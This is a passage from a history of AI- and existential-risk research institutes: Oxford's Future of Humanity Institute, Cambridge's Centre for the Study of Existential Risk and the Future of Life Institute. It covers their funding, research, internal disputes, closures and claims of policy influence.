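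The argument depends on people building a machine that pursues its own goals across a wide range of situations. Eric Drexler, an engineer at the institute known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned this assumption in a 2019 report. He argued that many tasks don't require such a machine, and that companies would be more likely to build a large collection of specialised AI services, with many of the same benefits and fewer of the risks. Baum made a similar point years later, telling Ough that he thought AI was developing into many systems rather than a single one that breaks out and takes over, but that the technology might change direction again.

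Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book in public. Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on dangerous future technologies. Ough suggests the book may also have made people like Altman more aware of how powerful AI could become, and so encouraged the race Bostrom had warned about. When Ough asked whether the institute had been a success, Bostrom said it was too early to tell.

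The story is mixed evidence for studying different dangers together. By surveying all the existential risks, Bostrom found out how little anyone had worked through the problem of superintelligent AI, and the comparison led him to concentrate on it. But someone who had set out to write only about AI could have reached the same conclusions, and Bostrom's wider survey never appeared as a book.

### The Amlin project on catastrophe models

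While Bostrom was finishing "Superintelligence", some of his colleagues were studying the computer models that insurers use to estimate losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters. The institute already had a link with insurers through Peter Taylor, an associate who had started a network to bring them scientific knowledge of risk. The insurance and reinsurance company Amlin funded the work on models, a joint project with the institute, from 2013 to 2016. Reinsurers sell insurance to other insurers, so a mistake in their estimates can spread widely. Sandberg believes the Amlin project was the first industry collaboration in the history of philosophy at Oxford.

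Amlin worried because so many insurers relied on the same few models. If they all use a model that underestimates hurricane losses, they all charge too little and hold too little in reserve, and a single storm can bankrupt many of them together. Their mistakes would partly differ if each made its own estimates, so a storm that ruined one company might leave others able to pay. An Amlin manager interviewed in the trade magazine Leader's Edge (2015) compared the danger of shared models with the American mortgage crisis, when defaults far exceeded the models' range and "the whole market went at the same time".

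The researchers treated shared models as hidden connections between companies that appear to make independent decisions. They also studied how people check models for errors. A modeller who checks surprising results more carefully than reassuring ones will tend to miss the errors behind the reassuring results, so the model becomes biased even if each correction is right. Thirty academics and practitioners contributed to a white paper in November 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). The project also produced a scoring system that companies could use to measure how much their use of models adds to systemic risk.

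The work applied the institute's general concern with flawed calculations to a practical problem. This fits the founders' claim that fields dealing with rare disasters share problems of method, but not the claim that specialists overlook such dangers, because Amlin noticed this one first and took it to the philosophers. Sandberg calls the results useful but says the project was never a natural fit, and the institute passed the subject on to the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) at Oxford. INET Oxford's *Preventing insurance industry bankruptcy cascade requires more diverse risk models* summarises a later study from there, which found that insurers should use a wider range of models to avoid a chain of bankruptcies. Only three companies then supplied most of the professional models.

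### Where the money came from

Sandberg divides the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 into 60 per cent from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. These shares leave out the European grants, so they understate how much the institute relied on public research money. The sums below come from his account.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School, founding grant and extensions | £1.3 million |
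| 2012–2014 | Martin School, programme on future technology | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Other private donors | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, first round of AI grants | $1.8 million |
| After "Superintelligence" | European Research Council, for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
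| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has close links to effective altruism. Its 2018 award alone was about three times the total the institute had received from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors up to 2016, and was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

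Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes awards to the institute of up to £13.4 million over three years. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) reports that £6 million came at the start and that the donors had set the rest aside mainly for recruiting staff. Much of the money remained unspent because the faculty had few administrators to handle new appointments and later stopped appointments altogether. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more to a group like this than a very large sum.

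### How the institute worked

Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. Its researchers looked for a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted other people to it and then left it to them. One example is a programme on the effects of future technology, which began in 2011. Two of its researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, produced the famous estimate that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation, a figure that Sandberg considers widely misunderstood. Another Oxford programme then took over the subject.

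Bostrom tried to protect his staff from ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. They held few meetings about plans or organisation and many about ideas. Whiteboards covered the walls of the central room, where people worked on problems together and left the most interesting results up for days or weeks. Sandberg writes that he often failed to reach his office in the morning because somebody drew him into a conversation on the way.

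Most researchers had contracts of only two or three years. Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss people, so Bostrom used short contracts to take a chance on unusual candidates, and offered an extension to roughly 30 per cent of them. Sandberg thinks this selected people who loved the work over people who wanted a career. The drawbacks were that most researchers had to leave within a few years and that the faculty could later close the institute by letting the contracts run out.

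The institute found it hard to recruit even when it had money. Plenty of people applied, but many wanted to stay within a narrow topic and had little interest in connecting it with other people's work. In 2018 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt set up the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to explore and learn from colleagues in other fields. The institute also began funding doctoral students elsewhere in Oxford, in subjects including law, engineering, medicine and zoology.

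The largest team studied AI governance, the rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe started the team in 2017, because a technical solution to AI safety would be of little use if companies and governments failed to adopt it. The team published a research agenda for the field and a study of China's AI capabilities, and helped organise a workshop that led to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Other researchers worked on engineered pathogens, population ethics, extraterrestrial life and the moral status of digital minds. They also wrote papers on the dangers of particle accelerators and on the natural rate of human extinction.

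This way of working produced ideas faster than finished publications. In 2019 the staff held a brainstorming session on existential risks to the institute, in which they listed dangers in a shared document and voted on them. Ten people voted for the suggestion that too much of the research stayed in private documents, and no suggestion received more than fifteen votes. One participant told Ough that the list of dangers had also stayed in a private document. The list included several versions of trouble with the university administration.

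### The freeze and the departures

In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds. It allowed some exceptions after negotiation, but the institute could no longer replace most of the people who left when their contracts ended.

By then the institute and the university had been irritating each other for years. One of the institute's administrators counted the 308 emails it took to get a small grant into its account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and the staff began to use "one Oxford" as a unit of administrative work. Faculty members complained that institute staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. Ough adds in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an *Asterisk* magazine article, that the institute once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, leaving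 the faculty to pay the monthly bill.

The disagreement also affected research. In early 2020 the biosafety team noticed the new coronavirus and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. Jan Kulveit then led a forecasting project that advised several governments, and its website reached 10,000 users a day. A donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world and warn of a second wave. The project needed outside software engineers, and the university found it too difficult to accept the grant on those terms, so the expansion never happened. Kulveit concluded that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and feared they would also be too slow for the other dangers the institute studied.

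The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more independence, and staff told Ough that the university reacted badly. In 2021 the AI governance team left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with the staff, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant, but said it set the institute back by about a year in its dealings with the administration.

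By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. For a few months the researchers hoped for a new donor in Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who planned to give large sums to longtermist projects. Some of the institute's staff travelled to his base in the Bahamas. His business collapsed that autumn, and its customers learned that he had defrauded them.

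### The 1996 email and the closure

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to an online discussion group in 1996, when he was 23. He had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and that he believed this, and he had used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. He published the email himself because he had learned that Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, was likely to do so.

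Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was unfair and could lead to differences in cognitive ability. He did not say whether genes contributed to differences between groups, a question he called outside his expertise. Torres and other critics saw the email and the apology as evidence of a link between longtermism and eugenics, and some of the institute's staff disapproved of the apology.

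Oxford suspended Bostrom during an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere. He returned to work, but by the end of the year the faculty had decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, heard the news in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to ask for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

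### Competing explanations

Oxford has said little about its reasons. In a statement to the student newspaper Cherwell (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*), a university spokesperson called the closure a difficult decision and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. The university told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Bostrom, whom Oxford has not contradicted, reports a more specific reason, that the university lacked the administrative capacity to manage the institute. He also says he asked whether the email had played a part and the university said it had not.

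The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website blames "administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and Sandberg writes of gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. But he also admits that the institute put too little effort into university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and tried to keep its informal habits after it had grown too large for them. In personal comments reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a LessWrong forum discussion, he compares Oxford to a coral reef and the institute to a fish that grew too big for its hole.

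Others put more of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, who later helped start the Cambridge centre, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a deeply political setting. She also thought much of the research was poor. Baum disagreed, and gave Bostrom and his colleagues credit for supporting their public statements with serious work.

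The freeze began about two years before Bankman-Fried's collapse and the row over the email, so neither can have caused it. But either might have made the faculty less willing to renew contracts in late 2023, whatever the university told Bostrom. Cotton-Barratt's letter also came after the freeze, although the management problems he described were probably older.

The evidence also comes mostly from one side. Sandberg and other former staff have described the dispute in detail, but the philosopher who chaired the faculty from 2018 declined to comment. Ough tried to report both views, but *Asterisk* receives money from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor. It is unclear how far the faculty wanted to be rid of the institute and how far it was unable to run it.

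Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. The institute grew larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more people from other fields than philosophers. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers from outside philosophy. The founders had argued that dangers outside the existing disciplines need their own place of study, but the institute still had to follow the rules of philosophy.

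A cross-disciplinary group can survive in such a setting if it is more conventional. When Ough wrote his book, the same faculty still housed the Global Priorities Institute, which studied some of the same questions in a more traditional style. This suggests that the subject alone did not cause the Future of Humanity Institute's trouble. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked at the institute since its early years, told colleagues at a farewell gathering that its closure had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

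### Where the people and programmes went

Most of the senior researchers kept working on similar subjects. By 2025 Sandberg had joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new independent institute in Stockholm, and Armstrong had co-founded a company trying to develop safe AI. Drexler was still working on AI governance and strategy. Ord worked on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School and had joined former colleagues at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford, independent of the university, that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after AI has solved humanity's practical problems, and said he did not want to return to academia.

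Many of the younger researchers had already moved to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Jan Leike, who did technical safety research at the institute, later helped develop the method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He led the alignment team at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic.

The Centre for the Governance of AI is the clearest case of the greenhouse method working as Sandberg describes it. The institute was the first to house the new subject, and the team then grew and survived on its own. Ough thinks AI governance would have developed anyway, but more slowly and with fewer trained people. The centre's success only partly supports the idea of studying many dangers in one institute, since it specialises in one technology and had to leave the university to develop freely.

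Oxford also stayed involved in the subject. Within four months of closing the institute, the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty of Philosophy. It said the lab would do big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing, with an entirely new staff and a stronger emphasis on classical philosophy.

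## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge

Huw Price met Jaan Tallinn by chance when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen. Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price, who became Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge in October 2011, was intrigued to hear this from someone with such practical experience of the software industry. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, and the three decided to set up a research centre.

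The University of Cambridge announced the plan for the centre in November 2012 with an article that was mostly about AI. It opened with Jack Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker who had written in 1965 that an ultra-intelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and be the last invention humans ever made. Price compared people in that situation to gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their environment, not because humans are hostile to them. He and Tallinn also argued that the brain proves a skull-sized piece of matter can think, so it would be irresponsible to assume that computers will never match it. This is a fair argument that intelligent machines are possible, but it doesn't show when they will arrive or whether they will be dangerous. Price and Tallinn stressed that their projections were uncertain and saw this as a reason for more research.

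The founders also wanted to study biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. Price hoped that Cambridge's name would get people to listen to ideas that sounded like science fiction.

### An announcement without a centre

In November 2012 the founders had a name and a growing list of advisers, but no premises, staff or long-term money. The University of Cambridge has told government assessors that the centre was founded that month, but its *Director (Fixed term)*, a job advertisement from late 2024, gives the year as 2015, when the first researchers arrived.

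The centre took shape slowly. Tallinn gave a seed donation, and the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to house the centre and help with administration. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran research programmes at the Future of Humanity Institute, became acting manager in 2013 while keeping his job in Oxford. Part of Tallinn's donation paid the Oxford institute for a share of his time, and the institute used that money to hire part-time staff to do some of his work. The rest of the donation paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and grant applications. Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers joined the advisory board.

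Soon after the announcement, Price had suggested to the Oxford institute that they apply for grants together. In January 2013 they asked the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of basic research, to pay for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Its leaders were to be Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who studies sustainability and what one generation owes the next. The grant would have funded the centre's first research team.

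The proposal from the Cambridge centre (CSER) got through two rounds of assessment. In the third, the assessors ranked it highly but did not choose it. A bid to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council ended the same way. The applicants said their chances had always been low, because they were asking for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline.

That explanation fits the founders' claim that research on dangers outside any one discipline goes unfunded, but it comes from the unsuccessful applicants, and most bids for large European grants fail. The assessors also took the idea seriously enough to send the bid to the final round. The same council later funded the Future of Humanity Institute's work on decisions under extreme uncertainty, which suggests it would fund this kind of research when applicants framed it as a narrower problem.

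Private donors kept the centre going in the meantime. Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to the effective altruist organisation 80,000 Hours, added to Tallinn's money, as did Victoria Elenowitz, who managed a venture capital fund in New York. Their gifts paid for another year of workshops, publicity and applications.

### The first researchers

By March 2015 the centre could afford to hire, and it advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers to work on a project called "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk" (CSER, 2015). Three senior academics had projects for them. Dasgupta's was about the ethics and evaluation of such risks. The conservation biologist William Sutherland wanted help with horizon scans, structured searches for little-noticed developments that may matter later. Robert Doubleday, of the university's Centre for Science and Policy, was studying how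 to encourage responsible innovation. Applicants could also propose their own projects.

A reader of the LessWrong forum, where Ó hÉigeartaigh posted the advertisement, could not work out who should apply. The three academics were an economist, a conservation biologist and someone with a doctorate in geography, and the reader saw no obvious connection between them. The reader pointed out that no university has a department for "All the things that might possibly go wrong that would make us all die", and could not tell who would supervise a researcher whose field nobody else at the centre knew, which journals would publish the results, or what job might come afterwards.

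In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, Ó hÉigeartaigh passed on a reply from Price. Price wrote that the three academics all wanted to apply their expertise to extreme risks from new technology, and that the centre did not want to list the relevant fields because applicants would think of some it had missed. He expected researchers to publish mainly in the journals of their home fields and go on to careers there, spreading interest in existential risk among colleagues who had never considered it.

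Asked about supervision, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the centre would use outside experts in fields where it had none of its own. He had recently helped one candidate plan a project on cooling the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Cambridge could advise on the politics but not the climate science, so the candidate would have spent part of the time with a specialist's group in Germany. A funder turned the proposal down. Ó hÉigeartaigh also said that some of the new posts depended on grants for particular projects, while unrestricted money would pay for others. He expected later rounds to give applicants less freedom because the centre would need people for specific grants.

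Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who had been working at Google, started in September 2015. Yang Liu, a specialist in logic and decision theory from Columbia University, followed a month later, and Bonnie Wintle agreed to come from an Australian centre for biosecurity research in February 2016. By then Ó hÉigeartaigh had left Oxford to run the centre full time, and Price was working on it half time.

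The first large grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which the investor John Templeton endowed. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records an award of $2,744,668 for the three years from October 2015, with Price as director. The grant paid for three more research posts and a project manager. One researcher would study how to evaluate extreme risks, another would continue the work on responsible innovation, and the third would ask whether the culture of science is badly suited to managing such risks. Adrian Currie took up the last question in his work on creativity after he arrived in 2016.

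The centre recruited mostly people who had doctorates or were about to finish them, because it was trying to build an academic reputation inside a traditional university. Price wanted original thinkers, as Bostrom did at Oxford, but he also expected them to meet the standards of their own disciplines.

### Research beyond AI

Within a few years AI was only one part of the programme. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation during the first grant, Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed nuclear war, climate change and the loss of species before new technology. He said nuclear war had nearly started by accident several times, for example when somebody loaded the wrong training tape into a computer or when equipment mistook a flock of geese for missiles. He worried that two degrees of global warming could trigger feedbacks that led to three degrees, then four, five or six.

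Ó hÉigeartaigh compared losing species to pulling rivets out of an aeroplane, an image he borrowed from the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had lectured at the centre. One missing rivet makes no difference, and the next may not either, but eventually a wing falls off. He thought that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to cause a global catastrophe, but that those of the next few decades might be.

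He defined existential risk much as Bostrom had. The centre's official aim, however, is to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", according to CSER's *About us*. A civilisation can collapse and later recover, so this aim also covers some disasters that Bostrom would not call existential. The wider aim makes research on climate and biodiversity easier to justify. Researchers need only show that the loss of species could bring down the systems societies depend on, not that it could kill everyone.

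The second Templeton grant made the wider scope official, and its title no longer mentioned technology. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* records $1,606,435 for the three years from December 2019, about 40 per cent less than the first award, with Rees as director. The researchers called the earlier project a pilot. They now proposed to build tools for forecasting global risks and modelling the connections between them, to develop policies with the people who would use them, and to interest more governments and companies in the results.

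The papers from these grants cover varied subjects. The foundation's list for the first project includes a horizon scan of biological engineering, a review of the methods used to quantify existential hazards, and a study of how patent systems deal with controversial biotechnology. It also includes an article on the role of narrative in reconstructing the past and two on whether people can assign a probability to their own choice while deciding what to do. The second list has papers on population change and AI in farming.

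Some of the more distant subjects had a purpose. The centre had hired Liu to study problems in decision theory that might matter for advanced AI, including the question about one's own choices. The link between historical narrative and human survival is harder to see. Price's plan for his researchers made such papers likely, since people who want a career in their home field must write what it will publish. Some of the drift towards familiar academic problems that Bostrom had feared seems to have happened in Cambridge, but the plan also produced work that specialists could check and use.

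### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

In December 2015, three months after Avin started, the same group won a grant for work on AI alone. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016. The grant was worth just over $15 million at the time, more than five times the first Templeton grant.

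*$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) named Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as the new centre's leaders. The centre would have branches at Oxford under Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under the AI scientist Stuart Russell. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) says staff at the existential-risk centre and CRASSH developed the proposal, but the new centre would stand alone.

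The Leverhulme researchers would study more than catastrophe. Futurism, a technology news site, quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the new centre was meant to build on CSER's work on the risks of very capable AI and put it in a broader context, including different kinds of intelligence, autonomous weapons and the responsible development of technology. Philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists at the centre have studied how far people can inspect the workings of algorithms and how AI may affect democracy. In 2019 they ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that gave AI systems the kind of tests scientists use to measure animal intelligence.

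The award complicates Bostrom's warning that funders would neglect the strangest dangers. AI was the strangest of the main subjects in 2012, and three years later it attracted more money in Cambridge than all the others combined. But the trust was funding research on the opportunities of AI as well as its dangers, both near and distant, so the grant doesn't show that the trust shared the founders' fear of superintelligence.

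It is also unclear whether a centre covering many dangers had to come first. The people who wrote the proposal had met and worked together through the existential-risk centre, which is a point in its favour. But when they had the chance, they set up a separate institution for a single technology, and Price left his half-time role to lead it. Members of the Oxford institute also moved their work on AI governance into its own organisation.

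### Claims of influence on policy

The case study that Cambridge submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework is the fullest account of what the centre has achieved outside universities. British funding bodies use the framework to grade universities' research and allocate public money based on the grades. Part of the grade depends on the research's effects on the wider world, so universities have a strong incentive to make those effects sound as large as possible.

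The University of Cambridge's submission *Existential Risk* opens with the sweeping claim that, thanks to the centre, governments, policymakers and AI businesses around the world had paid more attention to existential risk and introduced measures to reduce it. Because the philosophy faculty made the submission, the university also credited the centre's philosophers with the research behind every example, although one of the main examples was the work of Dasgupta, an economist. The evidence for the individual claims varies a good deal.

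#### The parliamentary group

All-party parliamentary groups are informal clubs of MPs and peers who share an interest. They cannot make law, but they hold meetings, publish reports and give outsiders access to Parliament. In 2018 Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and her co-authors recommended creating one for future generations, in a special issue of the journal *Futures* edited by Currie. Researchers at the centre supervised the paper and then set up the group with MPs and peers from several parties.

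The centre provided the group's secretariat for the first year, and Haydn Belfield became the link between the two organisations in 2019. The group held five events in Parliament on managing technological risks, where four of the centre's researchers spoke. One of them, Simon Beard, wrote the report on the series. In late 2019 the group and the centre launched an inquiry into how policymakers take account of the long term.

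The university quotes the group's own coordinator, who wrote that the group "would not exist" without the centre's research. The coordinator worked closely with the centre and was hardly neutral, but the claim is easy to believe because the centre's researchers proposed the group, helped create it and ran its office. The evidence of the group's influence is weaker. The university reported that the group had advised civil servants at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and that speakers had mentioned it in parliamentary debates. This shows that the group was active and that some officials listened, but the university did not name any decision that the group had changed.

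#### The draft bill

John Bird, a member of the House of Lords, became co-chair of the parliamentary group in February 2019. On 1 March he visited the centre to discuss a cross-party campaign, Today For Tomorrow, and an accompanying Future Generations Bill. The centre's researchers advised on drafting the bill, which included some of the recommendations in the *Futures* paper.

Bird himself confirmed that without the centre's work the campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist. His statement is stronger evidence than the coordinator's because he was crediting the centre for a campaign he led. He was not a complete outsider, though, because he chaired a group that the centre had helped to found.

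He may also have given the centre too much credit. Wales passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015, so British politicians already had a working example before anyone in Cambridge wrote about the subject. The centre may well have determined when the campaign began and what some clauses said, but the idea could have come from elsewhere. The university claimed credit for a draft bill, which has no legal effect until Parliament passes it.

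#### The Vatican workshop

In May 2014 Dasgupta helped organise a workshop on sustainability with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and its sister academy for the social sciences, which advise the Pope. Afterwards he spoke to Pope Francis and encouraged him to talk about climate change in his speeches and to urge people to take better care of the planet. The Vatican published a report on the workshop in April 2015, with Dasgupta as one of its four corresponding authors. The Pope's encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'*, followed a month later, and the university wrote that the report had "partly informed" the encyclical.

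The university supplied signed statements for the parliamentary group and the bill, but for the Vatican it listed only the encyclical, the Pope's letter on climate change. The letter doesn't show whether Dasgupta persuaded the Pope, or whether the Pope had already decided on the subject or listened to other advisers.

The centre's share of the credit is doubtful too. At the time of the workshop, the centre had a part-time manager and no research staff. Dasgupta had been a professor at Cambridge since 1992 and had written about the environment long before the centre existed. The university nevertheless said the workshop used structured expert elicitation, a way of collecting expert judgements that limits group pressure and individual bias, and called this a particular strength of the centre. The centre goes further on its website, referring to workshops "we co-organised" that fed into the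 encyclical. The evidence supports the more modest claim that an economist connected with the centre helped run an important meeting and talked to the Pope.

Some of the smaller claims have the same weakness. The university said that the centre had significantly influenced the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, and as evidence it attached the researchers' advice to the Commission, which does not prove that the Commission took it. For two policy conferences in 2018, the university cited web pages about the events. It had better evidence that the centre had inspired the Finnish government to commission a report on existential risk, because a professor of international relations at Tampere University in Finland supported the claim.

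### Directors, money and a place in the university

Private donors became important again as the second Templeton grant ended in 2022. By June of that year the centre had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term survival of civilisation, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had also helped to found, gave a larger sum. Its *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes a $1 million grant and says the institute's support had allowed the centre to offer its next director a five-year post.

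According to the same grant notice, the centre's researchers produced 24 publications in 2022, including widely reported papers on the worst outcomes of climate change and on preparing for huge volcanic eruptions. They also held their regular conference on catastrophic risk, hosted a dozen academic visitors, and advised the office of the United Nations Secretary-General, the World Health Organization and several governments. Much of the advice was about pandemics and the nuclear risks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

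The five-year post went to Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University who had led a research programme on planetary threats. He took over in July 2023 from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been interim director and wanted to concentrate on AI. Connelly stayed for only about eighteen months before Columbia made him its vice dean for AI initiatives.

His successor's terms were much less secure. CSER's job advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered one year from January 2025. The post could become permanent only if the centre's new master's degree in global risk and resilience succeeded. One of the director's duties was to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", as its future there was still not assured twelve years after the launch.

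The degree is part of a more conventional strategy than the one at Oxford, where researchers did not have to teach. Students bring fees, and teaching gives a university a reason to create lasting jobs. The centre now has an assistant professor of global risk and resilience, Charlotte Hammer, who works on health security, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. In 2023 the centre joined the Leverhulme centre and a centre for "human-inspired" AI in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, which still listed all three in 2026. The existential-risk centre reports fourteen full-time staff, though it doesn't date the figure, and the university still asks the public for donations to it.

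The current director is S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, climate change and the effect of AI on people's ability to manage catastrophic risks. She came from the University of Helsinki in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She was still director in May 2026, so the appointment has lasted beyond its original year.

That month Amadae and colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki released a free textbook and online course on nuclear weapons. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, she argues that a new arms race is beginning, as the United States, Russia and China modernise their arsenals and other countries debate whether to acquire their own. She also thinks Britain may have broken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by taking back a type of nuclear bomb it gave up in the 1990s.

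Nuclear war is the least neglected technological danger, and scientists had been warning about it for nearly seventy years when Price and Tallinn shared their taxi. Amadae returned to it because many of the researchers and arms-control experts of the Cold War have died, and younger people need to learn what they knew. Her work also connects nuclear war to AI, the subject that first brought the founders together. Before moving to Cambridge, she wrote with Avin about machine learning and nuclear weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. She points out that leaders may have only about fifteen minutes to respond to an apparent attack, and fears that they will rely on AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation.

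## The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is an American charity that has never belonged to a university. Its staff bring researchers and politicians together, pay for other people's projects and campaign for laws and treaties, but do little academic research themselves. The institute therefore never had to satisfy a philosophy faculty, as the Oxford group did, or start a degree course to secure its future, as the Cambridge centre did. It depended on donors, and a single gift in 2021 made it far richer than either.

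### The founders and the launch

Five people founded the institute in March 2014. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, are cosmologists. Viktoriya Krakovna became a research scientist at DeepMind, and Meia Chita-Tegmark a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. The fifth, Tallinn, had already helped start the Cambridge centre.

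They launched the institute at MIT on 24 May with a panel discussion on the benefits and risks of future technology, chaired by the actor Alan Alda. The panellists were George Church, who works on synthetic biology; Ting Wu, who works on genetics; Andrew McAfee, who studies the economic effects of technology; Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics; and Tallinn, who came from the software industry. They discussed personal genetics, AI and how scientists can promote safe progress, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The institute's mission was to support research and initiatives for "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future", without singling out any technology.

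*UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (University of Washington, January 2015) described the institute as a volunteer organisation concerned with existential risks in general but "currently focusing" on human-level AI.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The institute held its first conference, which was entirely about AI, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers invited people who were building AI in companies and universities, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names nearly eighty people in its group photograph. Bostrom and Yudkowsky attended, as did Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh from Cambridge. Tallinn paid part of the cost.

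The organising committee included DeepMind's three founders, senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and Stuart Russell and Google's Peter Norvig, who had written the standard AI textbook together. Because the invitations came from such established figures, AI researchers could accept them without risking their credibility.

The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission. On the first full day, economists discussed how to gain from AI without harming workers. On Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others debated how and when somebody might build human-level AI. Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman did not speak about a possible intelligence explosion until that afternoon. Monday's sessions covered law and ethics. According to the programme, if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths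 a year on American roads, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits rather than receive thanks for the lives saved.

The conference produced a list of research priorities on technical, legal and economic problems, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*. The institute also published an open letter asking for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that more than seventy AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. They included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, DeepMind's founders, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

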